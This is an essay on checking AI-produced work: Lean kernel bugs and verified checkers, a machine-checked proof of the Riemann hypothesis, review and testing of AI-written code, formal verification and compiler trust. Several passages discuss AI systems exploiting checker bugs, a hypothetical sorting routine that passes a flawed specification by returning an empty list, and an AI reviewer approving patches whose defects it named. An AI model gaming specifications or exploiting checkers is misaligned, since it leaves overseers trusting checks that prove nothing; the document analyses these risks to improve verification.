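Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone could have used the same trick to "prove" anything. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Before checking certain complicated definitions, the kernel rewrote them in a simpler form. This could remove an unused expression, which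 the kernel then never checked. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught an invalid expression there, but the disproof sent its definition straight to the kernel.

Nanoda did inspect the expression, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof used an expression that neither checker caught. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before the report to Lean's developers, so a current copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

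Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean puts too much into its kernel. He also said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in security had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda had caught all of them. That answers part of Paulson's complaint, although a deliberate search found these mistakes, and no one was relying on a proof affected by them.

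People found very few serious kernel bugs over many years, but they were mostly writing honest proofs, so that record is little reassurance about an AI system that looks for bugs to exploit. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug unless somebody asked it to.

Breitner wanted a checker that was proven never to accept a false theorem. He began working with Claude on 30 July and abandoned his first design after a few weeks because it was too slow. Under his supervision, Claude then wrote a second checker, con-leche, and its proof. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets in which it is true. No contradiction has a model, so con-leche cannot accept one if set theory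 is consistent. It also checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

A bug in the compiler, the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program, could still make con-leche fail. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, a different programming language, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages in the same way. This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, and con-leche was written because of that kernel's bugs. The circularity would matter only if the proof happened to rely on another kernel bug, and checkers unrelated to con-leche provide separate evidence.

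Lean can also appear to accept a false proof even when its kernel has no error. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in a low-level function for cutting up text to make Lean display check marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long. Exporting a proof and running other checkers on it protects against this, because the export contains no program code that could interfere with them. But exports are getting very large. De Moura reports that one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion, which the external checkers cannot yet handle.

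### The Riemann hypothesis, certified in a day

For $s$ greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots = \prod_{p \text{ prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The product on the right has one factor for each prime, so facts about zeta are also facts about primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to $x$ differs from a known estimate by at most about $\sqrt{x}$ times a slowly growing factor.

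Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. The proof also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 3. Alpöge published no paper explaining it. He said a written version would have been an unreadable document of more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this figure was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages.

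Alpöge was open about not having mastered parts of the argument. He wrote that Claude had far outpaced him towards the end, and that he knew little about one of the main theories involved, automorphic forms on higher-rank groups. Automorphic forms are unusually symmetric functions. In some places he could only paraphrase a summary Claude had written, which he warned might make no sense.

None of this delayed the checking. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, after going through Buzzard's four questions:

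1. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not a lookalike.
4. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other developers accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda checked the 61.6-gigabyte export of the proof in 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three. The version of con-leche that came with Lean at first neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it did not support one kind of definition used there, but a newer version accepted it. Sutherland also confirmed that the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and published the files so that anyone with a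 large enough computer could repeat the checks.

A person still has to read about twenty lines to know what the machines checked. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, if $\zeta(s) = 0$, and $s$ is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of $s$ is ½. The statement would be false without the clause about even numbers, since −2 is a zero. The clause about 1 is there because zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib's definition assigns it about −0.977. If it had assigned 0, a version without that clause would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The mathematicians who first wrote the statement in Lean left the clause out, and two colleagues pointed out the problem.

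Mathematicians had settled this definition before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to make the theorem easier. That is a large advantage over Axiom's classification theorem, whose definitions came from an AI-generated library. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with Alpöge's release, so readers had to examine them from scratch.

A rival proof shows how long the traditional method takes. Alessandro Masullo of Stanford University had worked on it for twelve years, and it is less than 1,000 pages long. Aigner (2026) reports in *Riemann und die Maschine* that mathematicians had already been checking it for months when Alpöge announced his result. They had not finished, though the president of the American Mathematical Society said the proof looked promising.

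### From 17 million lines to a partial explanation

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published a Lean proof of the same theorems in two editions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original proof's length, and a more readable one has about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six kernels he tried accepted the compact edition. The theorem statements have the same wording in the original and new proofs, but the proofs use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked that every underlying definition is equivalent.

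Mathematicians can already follow the proof in outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps.

1. Construct certain sums over primes and show that they never rise above about $x^{1/2}$, throughout ranges of $x$ that begin as far out as one likes.
2. Suppose that zeta had a zero with real part 0.6. The sums would then have to fluctuate by about $x^{0.6}$, which would carry them above that limit. So there is no such zero, and the same reasoning works for any real part greater than ½.
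3. Zeta has a symmetry that pairs each zero to the left of the line at ½ with one to the right. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left either.

The second and third steps use well-understood methods, and Lean has checked them separately, assuming the limit on the sums. Almost all the difficulty is in proving that limit. The proof derives it from long chains of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one automorphic form into another. A chain has about $\sqrt{x}$ links, or about a thousand when $x$ is a million.

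Nobody has yet written out this part for people to read. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to explain the proof in the style of classical number theory. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which states the limit on the sums. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, proves none of them outright, and lists the points it takes from the Lean code. It dates from 22 November, before Sernau's shorter version appeared.

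Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, used Sernau's version and Rubinstein's guide to give a much shorter derivation on 2 December. This derivation states what remains to be proved more simply, but still does not derive the crucial bound. On 1 December, the number theorist Jack Thorne had lectured on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). This is quick progress for a two-week-old proof, but Buzzard's remark soon after the release, "we don't even know why the theorem is true", still applies to the hardest step. McBurnett (2026) quotes the remark in *After the heroes*, an essay on what is left for mathematicians to do.

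### Proofs that people understood sooner

Experts understood a related result, a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, much faster. Under this hypothesis, the real part of a zero never exceeds some fixed number below 1. It is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which sets that number at ½. An OpenAI system's proof was among the results of 6 October, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that human experts had worked through it.

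Those experts had an advantage, because the proof relies partly on techniques that two of them, Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered. Mathematicians had expected any proof to need new concepts, but Dunn called this one "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Like a grandmaster learning one of AlphaZero's ideas, the experts had to learn a new combination of mostly familiar things.

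Researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, so a machine's first proof may be much more complicated than the theorem requires. Alpöge said that most of his own proof would probably turn out to be unnecessary. The hard step may also become simpler as people work on it, but neither earlier case shows that it will, because one proof used familiar ideas and the other could be replaced by a much shorter one.

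AI proofs may also be harder to follow because AI systems organise arguments differently. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results each proof cites. The AI systems' citations resembled each other almost twice as closely as they resembled those in the human proofs, and human and AI proofs were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs. The study shows only that such differences exist in Euclid's geometry, which is very different from automorphic forms, and it doesn't show how much they slow readers down.

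### How much of the work depended on AI

AI took part in nearly every stage of the Riemann case, including the stages meant to let people check it or understand it.

| Stage | What AI did | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the proof | Claude worked with Alpöge and led towards the end | Run independent checkers on the export |
| Writing the verified checker | Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof | Check that proof with the official kernel, and use unrelated checkers too |
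| Running the checks | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran Sutherland's and Rubinstein's | Repeat them from the published files |
| Shortening the proof | Claude helped Sernau and his colleagues | Compare the statements and run the checkers again |
| Writing the draft guide | Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini helped Rubinstein | Read the argument and follow each step |
| Explaining it to the public | Claude wrote at least one illustrated introduction | Compare it with a reliable mathematical account |

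The introduction in the last row is Dunn's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), which credits Claude Fable 5.2 as its writer and the Yale biologist Casey Dunn as the person who requested it.

The checkers can test whether the new proof establishes the same statement regardless of how Sernau and Claude arrived at it, so it hardly matters that AI did the shortening. Con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the proof, is more of a concern because models from one company both wrote it and found the proof. But nanoda and the official kernel, which people wrote, also accepted the proof.

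No kernel can test whether an explanation is good. A complete explanation is itself a proof in ordinary mathematical language, so a reader who can follow every step does not need to trust the AI system that drafted it. Rubinstein's guide does not yet fully explain its main inequality, although it clearly marks what is missing. A popular account with no full argument behind it gives readers even less to check. An AI system could write a clear, convincing account that was wrong about how the proof works, even though the theorem was true.

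Explanations by the system that found a proof also reveal little about how it reached the result. Terence Tao made this point about AI tools in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, noting that human authors usually help their readers by describing the insights and false starts behind a result. He added that companies keep the workings of many models secret. Alpöge did publish a rough timeline of the main ideas, but Claude compiled much of it from the record of their work.

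### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object that checking of this kind misses the purpose of a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that proofs have a special status because, in principle, anyone can go through the steps and see why the result holds without taking anybody's word for it. This requires a proof to be intelligible and shareable, and its ideas then help other mathematicians do further work. They accept that human proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, which the mathematical community has learned to find through long public discussion. The Riemann proof gives people no insight to discuss, so in their view it does not serve a proof's purpose.

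Hales instead values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization", as he wrote in October, before the Riemann proof appeared. By that standard a formal proof is better than an ordinary one, because a machine checks the steps that a tired referee might skip. He had learned how fallible refereeing can be from his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, which depended on long computer calculations. Its referees spent years on it and could not fully certify it, so he set out to produce a formal version.

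Another reply is that many human proofs also cannot be checked by one person. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills well over 10,000 journal pages by many authors, and most mathematicians who use the theorem take it on trust. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that experts understand each part, even if nobody has read the whole, and that is a real difference from the Riemann proof. However, someone who distrusts the experts can now rerun the Riemann check at home or on a rented computer, and cannot do the same for the 10,000 pages. The machine check replaces some of the trust in people with trust in several independent programs.

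*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that mathematicians may always have mistaken proof, their method of checking intuitions, for what makes mathematics valuable. It argues that proof became dominant because no other method of checking worked on a large scale. If so, machines can take over the checking without taking away the main value of the subject, though somebody still has to supply the ideas.

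Much of the dispute is about what "proof" should cover. Nobody involved denies that the theorem is now known to be true or claims to understand fully why. De Toffoli and Duede are right that this lack of understanding matters, but "empty triumph" goes too far, because just knowing that the theorem is true settles many other questions. Tao's position lies between theirs and Hales's. He argues that a proof must be more than correct and readable to contribute to its field. Other mathematicians also have to absorb the result, restate it in its natural generality and find "its right proof rather than its first proof", a process he calls *canonicalization*. He thinks this is the slowest stage and the one that AI can speed up least.

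### What people can do with a theorem nobody understands

People can use a machine-checked theorem as a premise before they understand its proof. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". The proof made them all unconditional at once. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers whose guarantee depended on the generalised hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, under that hypothesis, any composite number $n$ fails the test for some base no larger than $2(\ln n)^2$. For a 100-digit number, this means trying at most about 106,000 bases. A programmer who runs the test needs the hypothesis to be true but doesn't need to know why. The practical gain is small, since another fast test with an unconditional guarantee has existed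 since 2002.

Relying on a theorem in this way is safer than deploying most other artifacts. An air conditioner can meet its specification and still poison someone, but a theorem has no effects beyond what follows from its statement. Once people have the right statement and a valid proof, it doesn't matter whether the system that produced the proof was honest. Formal theorems are therefore close to the best case for accepting work from a far more capable system. Anyone running the original Lean files still needs a sandbox, as with any software of unknown origin.

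People can also experiment on a formal proof. They can remove an assumption and see which steps fail, replace a section with a shorter argument, or check one part separately, as with the second and third steps of the Riemann proof. Having every step doesn't guarantee an explanation. Jonas and Kording had a complete map of the microprocessor's transistors, and it didn't give them one. But mathematicians studying the Riemann proof have a better starting point than Jonas and Kording did, because its intermediate results are stated exactly and some of its ideas are familiar.

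It is much harder to adapt a proof without understanding it. Someone who knows only that the Riemann hypothesis is true cannot tell whether the method of proof would work for other functions, or why it would fail. An AI system could try the extensions and supply a checked proof of each one that worked, so mathematicians might keep collecting theorems without learning the method. They would depend on the system for every new case, and they would learn little from a failed attempt, because they couldn't tell whether the method had reached its limit or the system had stopped searching too soon.

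The code may also be of little use to anyone else. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that "a formal artifact is not worth much if nobody uses it". They describe a project to formalise a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. A company's AI system finished before the project team did, but the team found that cleaning up the system's code was more trouble than starting again, and threw it away. The team used plenty of AI help to write the replacement, so it was objecting to the quality of the code, not to the use of AI. The paper also names results that AI companies handled well, including OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which added to people's understanding and which other mathematicians built on.

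The sphere-packing theorem and the Riemann hypothesis are about objects people defined long ago. A far more capable system might prove important theorems about objects it had defined itself, for reasons people did not yet understand. Mathlib would contain no vetted statements to compare these theorems with. Checkers could still confirm every step, but mathematicians would have to learn the new definitions, and why they were worth making, before they could say what the theorems meant.

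## AI-written software: review, testing and formal verification

Unlike a theorem, a program can have side effects when it runs on real machines, and few programs have a complete statement of what they must do. People already accept AI-written programs on a large scale. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for a 2026 report and found that AI accounts for 42 percent of the code they commit (add to a project's record). Only 48 percent always check AI-written code before committing it, although 96 percent do not fully trust it. Developers can check the code by reading it, testing it, or proving that it meets a specification.

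### Reading the code

Someone who reads a program's code can find mistakes that nobody thought to test for, and may come to understand the program. But reading code takes skilled people a lot of time, and they miss many flaws. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed 12 small programs containing 48 planted flaws. Those working without AI help found a median of 50 percent of the flaws, far fewer than the 95 percent assumed in the earlier calculation about reviewers. About seven in ten of the flaws made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it do the wrong thing.

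These reviews took an average of 42 minutes, for programs that averaged about 250 lines. At that pace, one person would need about a year and a half to read a million lines. It would probably take longer, because the parts of a large program affect one another.

In other reviews in the experiment, developers started with comments written by GPT-4 and again found a median of 50 percent of the planted flaws. They mostly looked at the code GPT-4 had commented on, and its comments covered only 42 percent of the flaws on average. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the researchers also simulated a perfect one by giving some developers a list of every planted flaw and telling them an AI system had written it. These developers usually reported all the flaws, but they saved no time because they still had to check each comment against the code.

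What reviewers find also depends on what they look for. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) showed 150 developers code with two security flaws: an error message that exposed private data and an outdated method of protecting passwords. Without special instructions, 3 percent found the first flaw and 21 percent found the second. Among developers told to look for security problems, about 46 percent found the first and 62 percent found the second. Adding a checklist made no further difference, even when it was tailored to these two flaws. The instruction worked because it told reviewers what kind of flaw to expect, which people may not know when a far more capable AI system wrote the code.

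AI reviewers can read much faster, but they need to know what the code is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments on sets of five functions with one planted bug in each. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a loop that stops one step too soon. When finding the bug required knowing an unstated convention of the field, detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. One function used the wrong method to estimate values between known points. All five reviews raised a different issue and declared the code correct. A more capable reviewer might guess the convention or ask about it, but the code alone did not show which method its users wanted.

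An AI reviewer may find a flaw and approve the code anyway. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested Claude models on patches (small changes meant to fix a problem) that looked plausible but were wrong. On its high-effort setting, Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, including 16 whose defects it had named in its own review.

### How much AI-written code people review

On the code-sharing site GitHub, developers and AI agents propose changes to a program by opening *pull requests*, which others can review before someone merges them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. AI systems alone reviewed most of the rest, so people took part in reviewing only about 16 percent of the total.

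People often skip reviewing each other's code too. In projects that allowed a comparison, 29 percent of AI-written pull requests and 35 percent of human-written ones had no review. People took part in reviewing about 30 percent of each kind. But about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent on human-written changes. A count of reviews can therefore overstate how closely people examined the code.

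Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied merged code changes in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written changes had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written changes, about 14 percent. However, the developer who had asked the agent for the change was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of the AI-written pull requests, compared with a corresponding figure of 21.5 percent for human-written ones. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

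Reviewing AI-written code also seems to take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds when AI had written the code. In Sonar's survey, 38 percent of developers said AI-written code takes more effort to review than a colleague's.

### Whether checking becomes the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the capacity to check work will limit how much people gain from AI. In the paper's model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which grow much more slowly. More and more work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

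Competition pushes firms to use work that nobody has verified. Suppose 2 percent of software changes contain a serious flaw, and a review costs $300 and catches half of these flaws. Each flaw does $50,000 of damage, but the firm bears only $5,000 of it and its customers bear the rest. A review saves the firm $50 on average ($0.02 \times 0.5 \times \$5{,}000$), so the firm has no financial reason to pay for it. The same review saves the firm and its customers $500 in total, which is more than it costs.

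Catalini and colleagues expect skilled checkers to become scarcer too, because AI is taking over the junior work through which people learn to judge code. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both systems miss the same kinds of errors. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini compares unverified work to a debt that will eventually come due.

A study of more than 700 software firms found that coding agents significantly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software the firms shipped, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). This is some evidence of a bottleneck between writing code and shipping it. Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) identifies review as the next bottleneck.

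The argument is weaker where machines can do the checking. When Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, programs checked the steps and people had to read only the short statement. Software firms could also avoid the bottleneck if tests and proofs replaced most of the code reading people do.

### Running the program on tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. If the program passes, it works for that input under those conditions. Running a test usually takes very little effort, but someone has to choose the input and know the answer. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion of them each second would need about $10^{22}$ years.

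Many benchmarks of AI coding ability count a program as correct if it passes a set of tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared this standard with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

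The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR adjusted for this strictness by treating 68 percent as a perfect score, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50. Even then, the AI models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests.

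Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the original problem, even though they passed tests meant to check for this. The AI systems had only one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. METR says that better prompting might fix many of the problems, so its study is better evidence about the limits of tests than about what current models can do.

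FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, tries to measure what maintainers want. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, from June 2026, describes how more than 20 maintainers defined what they would accept in their own projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission scores zero if it fails any requirement that would block acceptance. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports a false-positive rate 81 percent lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark, and says that the best models available at launch still struggled. Each task took about 40 hours of work to prepare, and few organisations could spend that long defining a good solution for every change to a program.

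Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI examined coding benchmarks and found that some tests were too strict because developers had written them to confirm one particular change. A different solution to the same problem could fail them.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

A proof can cover every possible input. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, finished a proof for seL4, a *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware). They specified what each operation may do, then used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the program always stays within that specification.

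The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code and took a little over two person-years to design and write. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including the work on tools. Early use had exposed 16 defects, and the verification found 144 more.

The proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler that translated the C into machine instructions, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level code all worked correctly. In 2013 researchers removed the need to trust the compiler for one type of processor by proving that the machine instructions matched the C code. Researchers also proved that seL4 can keep one program's data secret from another, but this proof did not cover information leaked by how long operations take. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let attackers extract data through such timing differences.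 The proofs were still mathematically correct, but they did not model the processor behaviour that these attacks exploited.

CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, has a similar history. Its developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the programs they translate. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported testing CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs, looking for cases where the compilers disagreed. They found more than 325 bugs, including some in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, such as the stage that reads the source code. Every other compiler also had a kind of translation error that the researchers had not found in CompCert's verified stages after about six years of computer time.

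AI systems have since made formal proofs much faster to produce. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 65 times as long as seL4's proof and took 11 days. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, and proving a mathematical theorem is different from verifying a program. But the proof checker con-leche is verified software, and it was in use as part of Lean less than four months after Breitner and Claude began work on it.

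Con-leche had an unusually clear specification, because logicians already knew what a proof checker must never accept. For most software, people would have to work out the specification first. The main specification of seL4 was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code. An AI system could draft a specification, but someone would still have to judge whether it describes what people want the software to do. Readers who miss half the flaws in a short program will probably miss some in a specification too.

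### A sorting routine with a valid proof

Suppose that someone asks an AI system for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, together with a proof that it works. The specification says that, for every input, the numbers in the output must satisfy

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \cdots \le y_n$$

The system delivers a routine that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the routine meets the specification for every input. The proof is very short, and any sound proof checker would correctly accept it.

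The specification does not require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A corrected version must also require each number to appear as many times in the output as in the input, because otherwise the list 3, 1, 3, 2 could lose one of its 3s.

| What the specification requires | An output it allows |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | An empty list |
| Ascending order and the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
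| The same, using only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| The same, with every number from the input appearing at least once | 1, 1, 2, 3 |
| Ascending order, with each number appearing exactly as often as in the input | Only 1, 2, 3, 3 |

The fourth version is the easiest to mistake for correct. It fails only when the input contains a repeated number, so a reviewer who imagined a list without repeats would see nothing wrong.

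Running the first routine on the list 2, 1 would have exposed the error. Tests are therefore useful even for a program with a valid proof, because someone can recognise the right answer in a particular case even if they have not stated the general rule correctly. Proofs can also catch errors that tests miss. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to verify Timsort, a sorting routine in Java's standard library that programmers had relied on for years, and discovered that certain inputs would crash it.

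Even the last specification in the table does not require the routine to be fast or forbid it from sending a copy of the list to someone else. A routine that tried every arrangement of the list until it found an ordered one would meet the specification, but might need $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ attempts for 20 different numbers. Sorting is one of the simplest and best-understood tasks in computing, and a payment system or a hospital's record system has far more requirements that people could forget to write down.

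### Trusting the compiler

In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, pointed out that reading a program's source code is not enough to show that it is safe. The computer runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code, and a compromised compiler could add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The argument also applies to other tools that handle the program and to the hardware.

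A proof about source code has the same limitation. Researchers also proved that seL4's machine instructions match its source, which removes the need to trust the compiler but not the hardware. David Wheeler developed another defence, which is to rebuild a suspect compiler from its source using a second, independent compiler and compare the results. A match is good evidence against tampering, unless someone has tampered with both compilers in the same way.

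If AI systems come to write most software, it may be hard to find independent tools for checking it. If one system had written the program, the compiler and the proof checker, a proof that passed the checker would be weak evidence against a planted flaw. Older tools written by people could therefore become valuable, even if newer ones were better in every other way.

### Patching in a hurry

AI systems also find flaws in software that people already use. Once a flaw is known, organisations are under pressure to install a patch before attackers exploit it. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes this pressure as a reported factor in one of several large outages in November 2026. In October, an alert had urged organisations to fix flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. On 17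 November, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information went offline.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. The NSA said only that the network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true if the maintenance included the patching.

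Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that month. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between them or of a cyberattack, so the NSA case does not explain the others. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. The defect had therefore gone unnoticed through months of ordinary use.

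Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Delay is also risky because, according to Google, attackers now use AI to study new patches and work out which flaws they fix. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, thinks AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them.

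A patch can fix a flaw and still stop some machines from restarting, because its developers cannot test it on every system that will use it. Organisations can reduce this risk by installing a patch on a few machines first and keeping the old version ready. This is harder when AI systems keep finding serious flaws, and Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, predicts that businesses will struggle to upgrade ageing computer systems as this continues. A trial on a few machines also gives little protection against a planted flaw that stays inactive until the patch has been installed everywhere.

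## AI designs and forecasts accepted on test results

Nobody can prove mathematically that a drug will help patients or that an antenna will survive a rocket launch, because the outcome depends on facts about bodies and metals that no specification contains. People instead test drugs and antennas and accept the ones that work. Engineers were already doing this in the 1990s with computer-generated designs they could not fully explain.

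### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes a circuit that a computer program designed by trial and error in the mid-1990s. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. The program could use 100 logic cells on a chip that software can rewire, with no clock and no outside components. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones in any obvious way. Many people thought the task was impossible.

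The program started with 50 random wiring patterns. It loaded each one into the real chip, played ten half-second tones, each at one of two frequencies, and scored how much the output voltage differed between the frequencies. It then kept the best pattern, combined and randomly altered the better ones to make 49 more, and repeated the process. After about 4,100 rounds, the output was a steady 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. The experiment took two to three weeks.

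To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant and tested whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Several of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit perform worse, in one case severely. He suggested that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but did not establish which. A complete wiring diagram would therefore not have fully explained how the circuit worked.

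The circuit worked perfectly over the temperature range of about 10°C that the laboratory had experienced during the experiment. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the windows on a cold evening, the output began to flicker. When he loaded the design into a different area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, but another hundred rounds of trial and error restored perfect performance. Thompson did not try a second chip in this paper, although retellings often say the circuit failed on one. He proposed running future experiments on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages, so that only designs that tolerated the variation would survive.

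*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* points out that circuits tested in the real world can use features of their surroundings that nobody specified. It describes a later experiment in which researchers wanted a circuit that generated a regular oscillation. One of the successful designs was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers, so it passed only because of where it was tested.

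### An antenna that went into orbit

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small Space Technology 5 satellites, with antennas that looked like bent paper clips. Computer programs had designed the antennas by a similar process of variation and selection, but scored the candidates in simulation. Engineers built the best design from each of two programs, and Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both outperformed an antenna the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

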